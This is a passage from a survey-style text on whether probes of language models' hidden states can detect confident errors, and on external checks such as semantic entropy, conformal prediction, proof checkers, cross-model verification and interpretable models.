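Some researchers think hidden states show whether a model is recalling something it learned or making something up, and how strongly it favors one answer over the others, but not whether the answer is true. This would limit any confidence signal, because a probe cannot read information that the network does not contain, and understanding the mechanism would not add it. Recall and a strong preference for one answer usually accompany correct answers, which would explain why probes score well. But a model can recall a falsehood as easily as a fact, and its hidden states may then look much as they do for a correct answer. The result is a *confident error*, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently or with high probability. Readers most need a warning about these errors because they have little reason to question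 them.

### Why a learned falsehood might leave no mark

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If most documents give the wrong birthplace for a politician, the model predicts them best by learning the wrong birthplace, and it learns this the same way it would learn the right one.

Two worlds could contain exactly the same documents, all saying that the politician comes from Lyon. This is true in one world, but in the other the politician comes from Lille. The same training run would produce the same weights in both worlds, and therefore the same hidden states for every question, so nothing inside the network could show which world it is in.

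This reasoning is conclusive only for falsehoods that nothing in the training text contradicts. Real documents often disagree. One website may have corrected the mistake, or another may mention that the politician went to school hundreds of miles from the supposed birthplace. If a model has learned both claims, its hidden states could reflect the conflict, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

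The argument also weakens one reason to expect a truth signal. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model has to treat true and false sentences differently because different text follows them. But what follows a sentence depends on what its writer believed. "The sun orbits the Earth" stands out because so many writers call it a misconception. If nobody has noticed a mistake, the text after it looks like the text after a fact.

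### What a truth probe may have learned instead

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a related doubt in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They assumed for the sake of argument that language models have beliefs, and asked whether a probe could read them. On textbook facts, a probe might do almost as well by detecting whether a statement is widely repeated as by detecting whether it is true, and a good score on more textbook facts would not show which it had detected.

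Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. At the three layers they tried, it labeled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly after training only on other topics. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that had found the model's judgment of truth should have reversed its answer when a "not" was added, but this one seems to have responded largely to the rest of the sentence.

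Levinstein and Herrmann think the question of whether language models have beliefs is largely empirical. They expect systems to track the truth in many contexts because it helps them reach other goals. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that a model cannot represent the world because it only learned to predict the next word. The philosophical point is only that, even if a model does keep track of what is true, a probe can score well without finding where the model represents it.

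Later work suggests that the failure on negations had more to do with the models than with probing. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the AUROC on one topic dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the signal themselves.

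An AUROC just above 0.5 is a very low bar, though. The statements were also about things like animals, cities and chemical elements, on which a capable model is presumably right nearly all the time. Where a model's beliefs are correct, a probe for truth and a probe for belief give the same results. The belief interpretation has problems too, because Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output often changed when a sentence was preceded by text irrelevant to whether it was true.

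### Errors that look like recall

To separate truth from recall, researchers need cases in which the model recalls something and is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out to collect such cases in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Their opening example is Barack Obama, whose name appears near "Chicago" in many documents. That association helps a model answer some questions about his career, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. The paper's example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago, is inaccurate; he taught there.

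If asked where Brenda Johnston was born, a model that has never learned anything about her might answer "Portland" because it is a plausible American city. Cheang and colleagues expected hidden states to reveal this kind of error but not the Chicago kind.

They asked two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. (The data contain no birthplaces, so the Chicago error is only an illustration.) To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the person's name, so that later positions in the text could no longer draw on it, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $P$ for the original probabilities, $Q$ for those after blocking, and $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ for their average, it is

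$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If blocking the name changes these to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.193. If blocking it changes them only to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.007, and the name had little effect on the answer.

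The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They classed wrong answers above it as association-driven errors, because the model relied on the name as much as it typically does when it is right. The other wrong answers, called guesses here, made little use of the name. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 guesses. The split between the two kinds of error is rough, because the average is a somewhat arbitrary threshold and many correct answers also fall below it.

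The sorting already used attention to the name, so association-driven errors would be expected to resemble correct answers in that respect. Their resemblance elsewhere in the network is more telling. Corrupting the hidden states at the name, or at the last token before the answer, affected association-driven errors and correct answers similarly, and affected guesses much less. By layer 25, the last-token states for guesses still formed a separate cluster, while those for association-driven errors were mixed in with those for correct answers.

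Cheang and colleagues then trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong answers with the same kind of error, and tested it on new examples. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Correct answers vs. guesses | Correct answers vs. association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
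| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| How popular the person is | 0.87 | 0.48 |

If a set of a thousand answers contains one error and a reviewer reads the most suspect answers first, the reviewer would read an average of about 70 correct answers before finding the error with an AUROC of 0.93, and about 310 with an AUROC of 0.69.

Training the model to decline gave a similar result. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse on 1,000 guesses and keep its answers on 1,000 correct cases, it refused 82% of new guesses. When they used association-driven errors instead of guesses, it refused only 33% of new errors of that kind. The model trained to refuse guesses also refused 28% of association-driven errors and 29.5% of correct answers, so it evidently could not distinguish between the two.

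The familiar-name features in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this view, since they can switch off a refusal whether or not the model can recall the particular fact.

### How much do the undetectable errors matter?

One reply is that most of the errors were detectable. Guesses made up 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers, so a warning that caught only guesses would still be useful.

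The share of errors that are guesses depends on how well known the person in the question is. Cheang and colleagues grouped these people by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of all answers were guesses and 1% were association-driven errors. In the most popular group, 34% were guesses and 14% were association-driven errors, so guesses made up about 71% of the mistakes. Famous people probably come up more often in real users' questions than in a random sample from a database. But even in the most popular group, where the detectors should do worst, most errors were guesses, which the detectors can catch.

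The results also don't support the strongest form of the view, that hidden states contain nothing to separate a recalled falsehood from a fact. The AUROC of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.72, well above 0.5, while token probability did no better than guessing on the same errors. The claim in the paper's subtitle is weaker, that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The results support that claim for two fairly small models and four kinds of fact.

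### What models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy

A model might have a usable confidence signal that ordinary probes miss. One way to check is to train the whole network, not just a probe, to predict its own success. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this with ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), then examined what the trained confidence was tracking.

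The models answered multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. Before answering, each model predicted how much probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics absent from the training questions. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Part of that rise may come from the change of method, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number and the trained ones used an added output, much as in Kadavath and colleagues' earlier experiment.

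A correlation of 0.73 looks like success, but accuracy and output consistency usually rise together, and either could produce it. Yax and colleagues therefore measured both. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency, for a question with $M$ options that have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, is

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favorite is right and 0.01 if the favorite is wrong. The formula for consistency does not use the correct answer, so a confidence signal based on consistency would be equally high in both cases.

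On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model often predicted high accuracy on questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

The arithmetic results showed the reverse, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is the best evidence against a general claim that confident errors cannot be detected, because the correlation with accuracy could hardly reach 0.99 unless measured confidence was lower on many of the problems the model gets wrong every time.

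Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. In the arithmetic set, the test category was easy multiplication, and the training categories included medium and hard multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. Medical topics such as ophthalmology have less in common with each other. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the confidence followed consistency instead. The same change appeared gradually across individual questions as their distance from the training data grew.

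The researchers call the two signals first-person and third-person knowledge. The first-person signal tracks how concentrated the model's own answer probabilities are, and it works on any subject. The third-person signal is learned from graded examples, which can show that the model does badly on a certain type of problem, as an outside observer could also learn. The first-person signal appeared early in training and the third-person signal later. When the researchers read the prediction from the middle of the network, accuracy tracking mostly disappeared. Consistency tracking survived, so that signal is more than a copy of the final output probabilities.

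The distinction may explain why Kossen and colleagues' probes for semantic entropy carried over to new tasks better than probes for correctness. It also suggests when third-person knowledge can help with confident errors. Mistakes in multiplication follow patterns, so a few thousand graded problems help predict whether a model will get the next one right. But knowing that a model names the wrong father for one celebrity barely helps predict whether it will name the wrong spouse for another. This is probably why Cheang and colleagues' detectors scored 0.69 or below even though they were trained on the same kind of error they were tested on.

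The study is limited because its models were small and compressed to fit on one graphics card, and they made their predictions before they had an answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma forms its confidence after the answer is complete, so a prediction made beforehand may miss something. Yax and colleagues write only that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside".

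### Confident errors about things the model knows

Some confident errors do not come from learned falsehoods. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong with high certainty in a different setting. They first asked the model each question six times and kept those it answered correctly every time. Then they placed each remaining question in a new setting, such as a message from a child with a school project. When the model answered wrongly, they measured its certainty using the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

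An answer counted as "certain" if it scored above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that cutoff. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had 0.9 or more.

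The child's message and the other setting, a story about two students with deliberate spelling mistakes, are slightly odd ways to ask a trivia question. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 56 ordinary prompts, which human raters judged to be neutral. The result barely changed, with 9% to 43% of such errors counting as certain. The errors themselves were uncommon, affecting 3% to 14% of the questions a model could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the prompts and the model. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when given the plain question, but placed it in the Pacific when instructed to give replies grounded in facts.

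HACK sorts errors by whether the model contains the correct answer and whether it responded with high certainty. To check the first distinction, HACK steered hidden states toward those of correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the right answer is already in the network. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model was found able to answer, and only 5% to 7% of the others.

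HACK's most important result for the debate about hidden states is that detection methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. A simple probe on the hidden states did only slightly worse on these, and it improved when the researchers included more of them in its training data.

This counts against the view, at least as applied to every confident error. When a model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one, its hidden states may contain signs of both, which a probe could detect. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply in these cases, because the model did learn the truth. But these experiments leave out questions that the model never answers correctly, which would include those where it has firmly learned a falsehood.

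### What happens when models admit ignorance

Developers are training models to say "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that if this training works best on guesses, the mistakes that remain will be harder to catch. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, since an answer that admits doubt already warns the reader.

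Training a model to refuse questions could raise the share of its errors that are hard to detect. In the refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues, the model learned to refuse 82% of guesses and 28% of association-driven errors. If 100 errors consisted of 84 guesses and 16 association-driven errors, the proportions they found, about 15 guesses and 12 association-driven errors would remain. The association-driven errors, which are hard to detect, would rise from 16% of the total to 43%. Total errors would still fall by almost three-quarters, but the model would also refuse nearly 30% of the questions it could answer.

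Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each trivia question a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 rewordings, different instructions and several sampling settings. If any of these produced the right answer, they assumed the model had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they counted the error as persistent and confident. With instructions asking only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent and confident. When they added an instruction allowing "I don't know", that share dropped to 4%, and the models expressed doubt in at least one setting for 32% of the errors.

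Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent confident errors in the original setup and 50% of those that remained when the model could admit ignorance. The argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The 50% figure covers only 4% of the errors, and the detectors' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 33 percentage points.

The drop from 36% to 4% may be the more interesting result. It is encouraging because the model did express doubt about most of its persistent errors when given the option. Of the uncertainty signals compared, those from inside the network were the best at detecting persistent confident errors, and those based on the model's words were the worst.

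### Scoring detectors on confident errors alone

Most studies report a single score for all errors. Because so many of these errors are guesses, a detector can score well while missing nearly every confident error. The natural test is to score detectors on confident errors alone.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They then built two sets of questions, one where all the errors were self-consistent and one where all were inconsistent. The sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers as each other, so a probe had equal training data for each. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two question collections,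 one on trivia and one on science.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same collection | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on errors that never vary. The probe did worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones, as the view predicts, but it still did far better than guessing, which is less expected. Consistency alone can't explain this, so something else in the hidden states must correlate with being wrong. Even if the probe had learned to treat very consistent answers as suspect, the semantic entropy results suggest that its AUROC would have been at most about 0.64.

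That something could still be third-person knowledge, such as a list of topics on which the model tends to be wrong. The lower scores on the other collection suggest that it partly is. Trivia and school science are also not very different, so the probe's scores might fall further on a truly new subject.

The problem does not seem to go away in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Those models are now old, and nobody has published the same count for the strongest current ones.

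Different models tended to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on the hidden states of a second model that read the answer improved detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison. This fits the two-worlds argument quite well. If a network has learned a falsehood, another network that learned something different may have the information needed to detect it.

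A decisive test would need tighter controls than any of these studies had. Both the right and the wrong answers should be ones the model gives every time, so that the probe cannot use consistency to tell them apart. They should also match in topic and in how popular their subjects are. The probe should be trained on some subjects and tested on others, and its accuracy should be compared with that of a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer. Without these controls, a probe could appear to read truth from the hidden states when it had only learned which questions are hard. The results should be reported separately for questions the model answers correctly in some other wording and questions it gets wrong in every wording.

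If the view is right, a probe should do no better than the text classifier on questions the model always gets wrong, and clearly better on those it can sometimes answer. If the probe did much better on both, hidden states would have to contain more than recall and consistency. The existing results are consistent with either outcome. Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 is close to what the view predicts, but the 0.86 at the top of Tan and colleagues' range is hard to reconcile with it.

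## The view that assurance must come from outside the network

A network's confidence comes from the same training as its errors, so a network that has learned a falsehood may show little sign of it in its hidden states. Some researchers conclude that the evidence has to come from outside the network, much as companies hire outside auditors because the people who made a mistake in the accounts are badly placed to notice it. Outside checks also work on commercial models whose developers withhold hidden states, and many of these checks keep working when the developer replaces the model.

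External checks vary a lot in how independent they are of the model. Asking a model the same question again needs no access to its hidden states, but all the evidence still comes from that model. A proof checker does not rely on the model at all.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model can give the same answer in many different wordings, so simply counting different strings of text overstates its uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the quantity that Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict, measures only how much the meaning varies. To compute it, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sorted ten sampled answers into groups. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, and another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgments. The weight of a group $c$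 is the total probability of its answers $s$ to the question $x$, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid x) \propto \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

The semantic entropy (SE) is the entropy of these weights.

When a company returns only text, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. This version performed about as well.

One example in the paper asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, but a model sometimes wrote G12D. Suppose ten samples came out like this:

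| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "KRAS G12C" | 4 | G12C |
| "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" | 2 | G12C |
| "KRAS G12D" | 3 | G12D |
| "EGFR" | 1 | EGFR |

The entropy of the four wordings is 1.28. Merging the first two rows leaves three meanings with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$\text{SE} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90.$$

The maximum is 2.30, reached when all ten answers have different meanings. A developer can pick a threshold above which the system declines to answer or calls a person.

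Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer and sampled three new answers to each question. They treated a claim as doubtful if the new answers disagreed with it or with each other. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case, "1 October 1998" and "1998" were put in separate groups, which made the model appear uncertain when it wasn't.

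The method takes a lot of computation. Besides generating the ten answers, it has to group them, which takes between 9 and 45 comparisons, each in both directions, depending on how much the answers differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) also describes the method as computationally demanding and offers a Bayesian estimate that requires less computation.

A more serious problem is that semantic entropy misses any error the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only errors that change with the random seed, which they call *confabulations*. How well semantic entropy works therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are confabulations. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.595, while a combination of 31 measures reached 0.825.

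*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an especially bad case of consistent answers being wrong. Participants in a graduate computer science course gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science questions with four options and collected 50 answers to each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent. When it reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. These models are no longer current, so the 48% is weak evidence about today's error rates, but it shows that strong agreement can be a poor sign of correctness on hard questions.

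### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Before language models, researchers often estimated uncertainty by comparing several networks. In an *ensemble*, each network starts training from different random weights, and disagreement between their outputs indicates uncertainty. Bayesian methods produce a similar range of outputs by running one network many times with random variation. Both approaches multiply the computation, which is a problem when a self-driving car must react in a fraction of a second. *A neural network learns when it should not be trusted*, from MIT News, describes a faster method from 2020, deep evidential regression, in which one run produces both a prediction and an estimate of the evidence for it. The uncertainty estimate then comes from the network itself rather than from an outside check. With this method, a network trained to judge distances in indoor photographs gave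 high uncertainty estimates for outdoor driving scenes.

*Conformal prediction* takes any confidence signal and uses graded examples to turn it into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a probability chosen in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard procedure. Here it is for a model that answers four-option questions, with $n = 9$ graded questions and a target of 80%, so the permitted error rate is $\alpha = 0.2$:

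1. For each graded question, take the probability that the model gave to the correct option and subtract it from 1. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Calculate $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$ and take the eighth score, $\hat{q} = 0.60$.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score would be at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

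If the model gives the four options 55%, 42%, 2% and 1%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 97%, the set contains only that option. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X$ is the new question, $Y$ its correct answer and $C(X)$ the set.

This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places the score is no higher than $\hat{q}$, so the set includes the correct answer. This holds even if the model is bad. But a poor confidence signal produces sets too large to be useful, so conformal prediction still needs a good signal, which could come from a probe.

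A strict target also requires many graded examples. For 99.9%, step 3 needs at least 999. With fewer, the required score would be past the end of the list, so the set has to include every option.

### Why the guarantee does not cover the case at hand

The 80% is an average over all the questions that might arrive. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. This would happen, for instance, if patients under 25 made up 4% of the total and the predictions were right for 99% of the others.

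An overseer who has one answer to approve would want the probability to hold for that particular case:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Mathematicians have proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When cases vary continuously, as patients do, a method that guaranteed it for numerical predictions would need intervals of infinite average length. Roughly speaking, this is because the exact case has never occurred before, so the data cannot rule out that it is an exception. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of impossibility result in a different way.

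Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, in which the 95% must hold within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A very simple method is to aim for 99.5% overall, because if only 0.5% of all predictions fail, at most 5% can fail within any such group. They proved that no method can meet this guarantee with much shorter intervals. Developers can get shorter intervals for a few groups they name in advance by calibrating each group separately, but an overseer may not know beforehand which groups will need this.

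The guarantee can also fail on average if conditions change after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets. It kept the questions the same but, after calibration, changed the sampling temperature or stored the weights with less precision. Tests that did not account for these changes substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

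Free text needs a different version, because there is no short list of options to choose from. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. The method is meant to guarantee that, with probability $1 - \alpha$, all the remaining claims are true. An empty answer meets this guarantee automatically, and at strict settings the filter often left little or nothing. The guarantee also broke down when the questions differed from the calibration set or the prompt contained distracting material. But small models that only compared each claim with a reference text did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, while using less than a hundredth of the computation, which supports the case for outside checks.

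### Tests and proof checkers

Some tasks allow a more direct check, such as running a program on a test case to see whether it gives the right result there, however confident the model was. A test can also catch mistakes that many models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 7.9% of coding tasks. Choosing among their answers could not have produced a correct program for those tasks, but running the programs exposed the failures.

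A test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. For example, the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed every supplied check.

A formal proof covers every case. In a language such as Lean, each step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean, and DeepMind reported that the system took up to three days to solve a problem.

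People can trust AlphaProof's proofs without knowing what its hidden states contained, because Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. This holds no matter how many faulty attempts the system made first. As with any formal proof, people still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they care about. Similarly, engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but the person who wrote the specification may have left out something important.

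Most work has no checker like this. No program can settle whether a summary omitted the point that mattered, whether a treatment suits a particular patient, or whether a contract protects the client well enough. A forecast can eventually be checked against events, but too late for anyone who had to act on it. Programs can check only some factual claims. A program could compare the revenue figures in Lijo's briefs with official filings, but many facts do not appear in any trusted database.

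### Checking with a second model

Where no test or proof is available, developers often have a second language model check the first. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem in a formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts as true, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

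$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept one in every thousand false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim once in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this happens about 300 times in a million, so the second model catches about 70% of the first one's errors. For two equally accurate models that rarely err, the share caught is roughly $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The second model is still a useful check, but a much weaker one than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

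Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different families barely helped. With one kind of probe that read verdicts from hidden states, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Individual error rates were high, so many shared errors were coincidences that diversity could not prevent. When errors are rare, nearly all shared errors come from the correlation, so using different families might help more than these results suggest.

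Other studies measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions and found an average of 60%, whereas picking wrong options at random would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a popular wrong option.

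Tan and colleagues found a lower overlap, 9.6%, between two models' repeated errors, but they counted all the questions that one model consistently got wrong, including those the other answered correctly. Their questions also had no list of options, which leaves more ways to be wrong. A second model is probably more useful for open questions than the multiple-choice results suggest. In Tan and colleagues' study, the most useful second model was larger than the first and from a different family. Adding a probe on its hidden states raised the AUROC for repeated errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

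Larger panels of models add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed among themselves. Unanimity still meant something, since the panel was right on only 72% of all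 items. For an overseer, though, disagreement is a good reason to look more closely, and agreement is a much weaker reason not to.

Some mistakes are common to nearly every model. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half that rate. No system that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, can be right on these problems.

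People can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their outputs were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. But this check misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

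### Should high-stakes decisions use neural networks at all?

Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that a separate explanation of a black box is bound to be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched it perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. The explanation also gives people a second model to troubleshoot. Much the same objection applies to a probe, which someone has to validate along with the network it reads.

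Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of completed forms contain at least one error. A list of three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS. A judge can see at once what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and take that into account. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, but a readable model helped the team find faults in the data.

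*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. This is hard to defend for language and images, because no readable set of rules can translate a novel or describe a photograph as well as a neural network can. The evidence for simple models comes mostly from structured data, such as tables in which every column has a clear meaning. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, though some interpretability can be built into those networks too. *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes a supporter of interpretable models who also concedes that simple models still perform worse than black boxes in some areas.

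Rudin's argument is strongest where a network is used out of habit. One reader of the blog post, who was estimating the fire risk of individual electric poles, found that a simple logistic regression did as well as more complicated models. In other cases, developers can combine the two approaches. A language model could extract a few facts from a long case file, and a short, published rule could make the decision from them. The language model might still misread the file, but a person could check each fact against the page it came from.

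## Do hidden states reveal more than the text and repeated answers?

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states and thousands of graded answers. There would be little reason to use one if the length of an answer, the difficulty of the question or the agreement between repeated answers predicted errors equally well. That would weaken the case that hidden states already offer a usable signal, which rests mainly on probes scoring well. It would also help people who want to assess a model's reliability without access to its internals.

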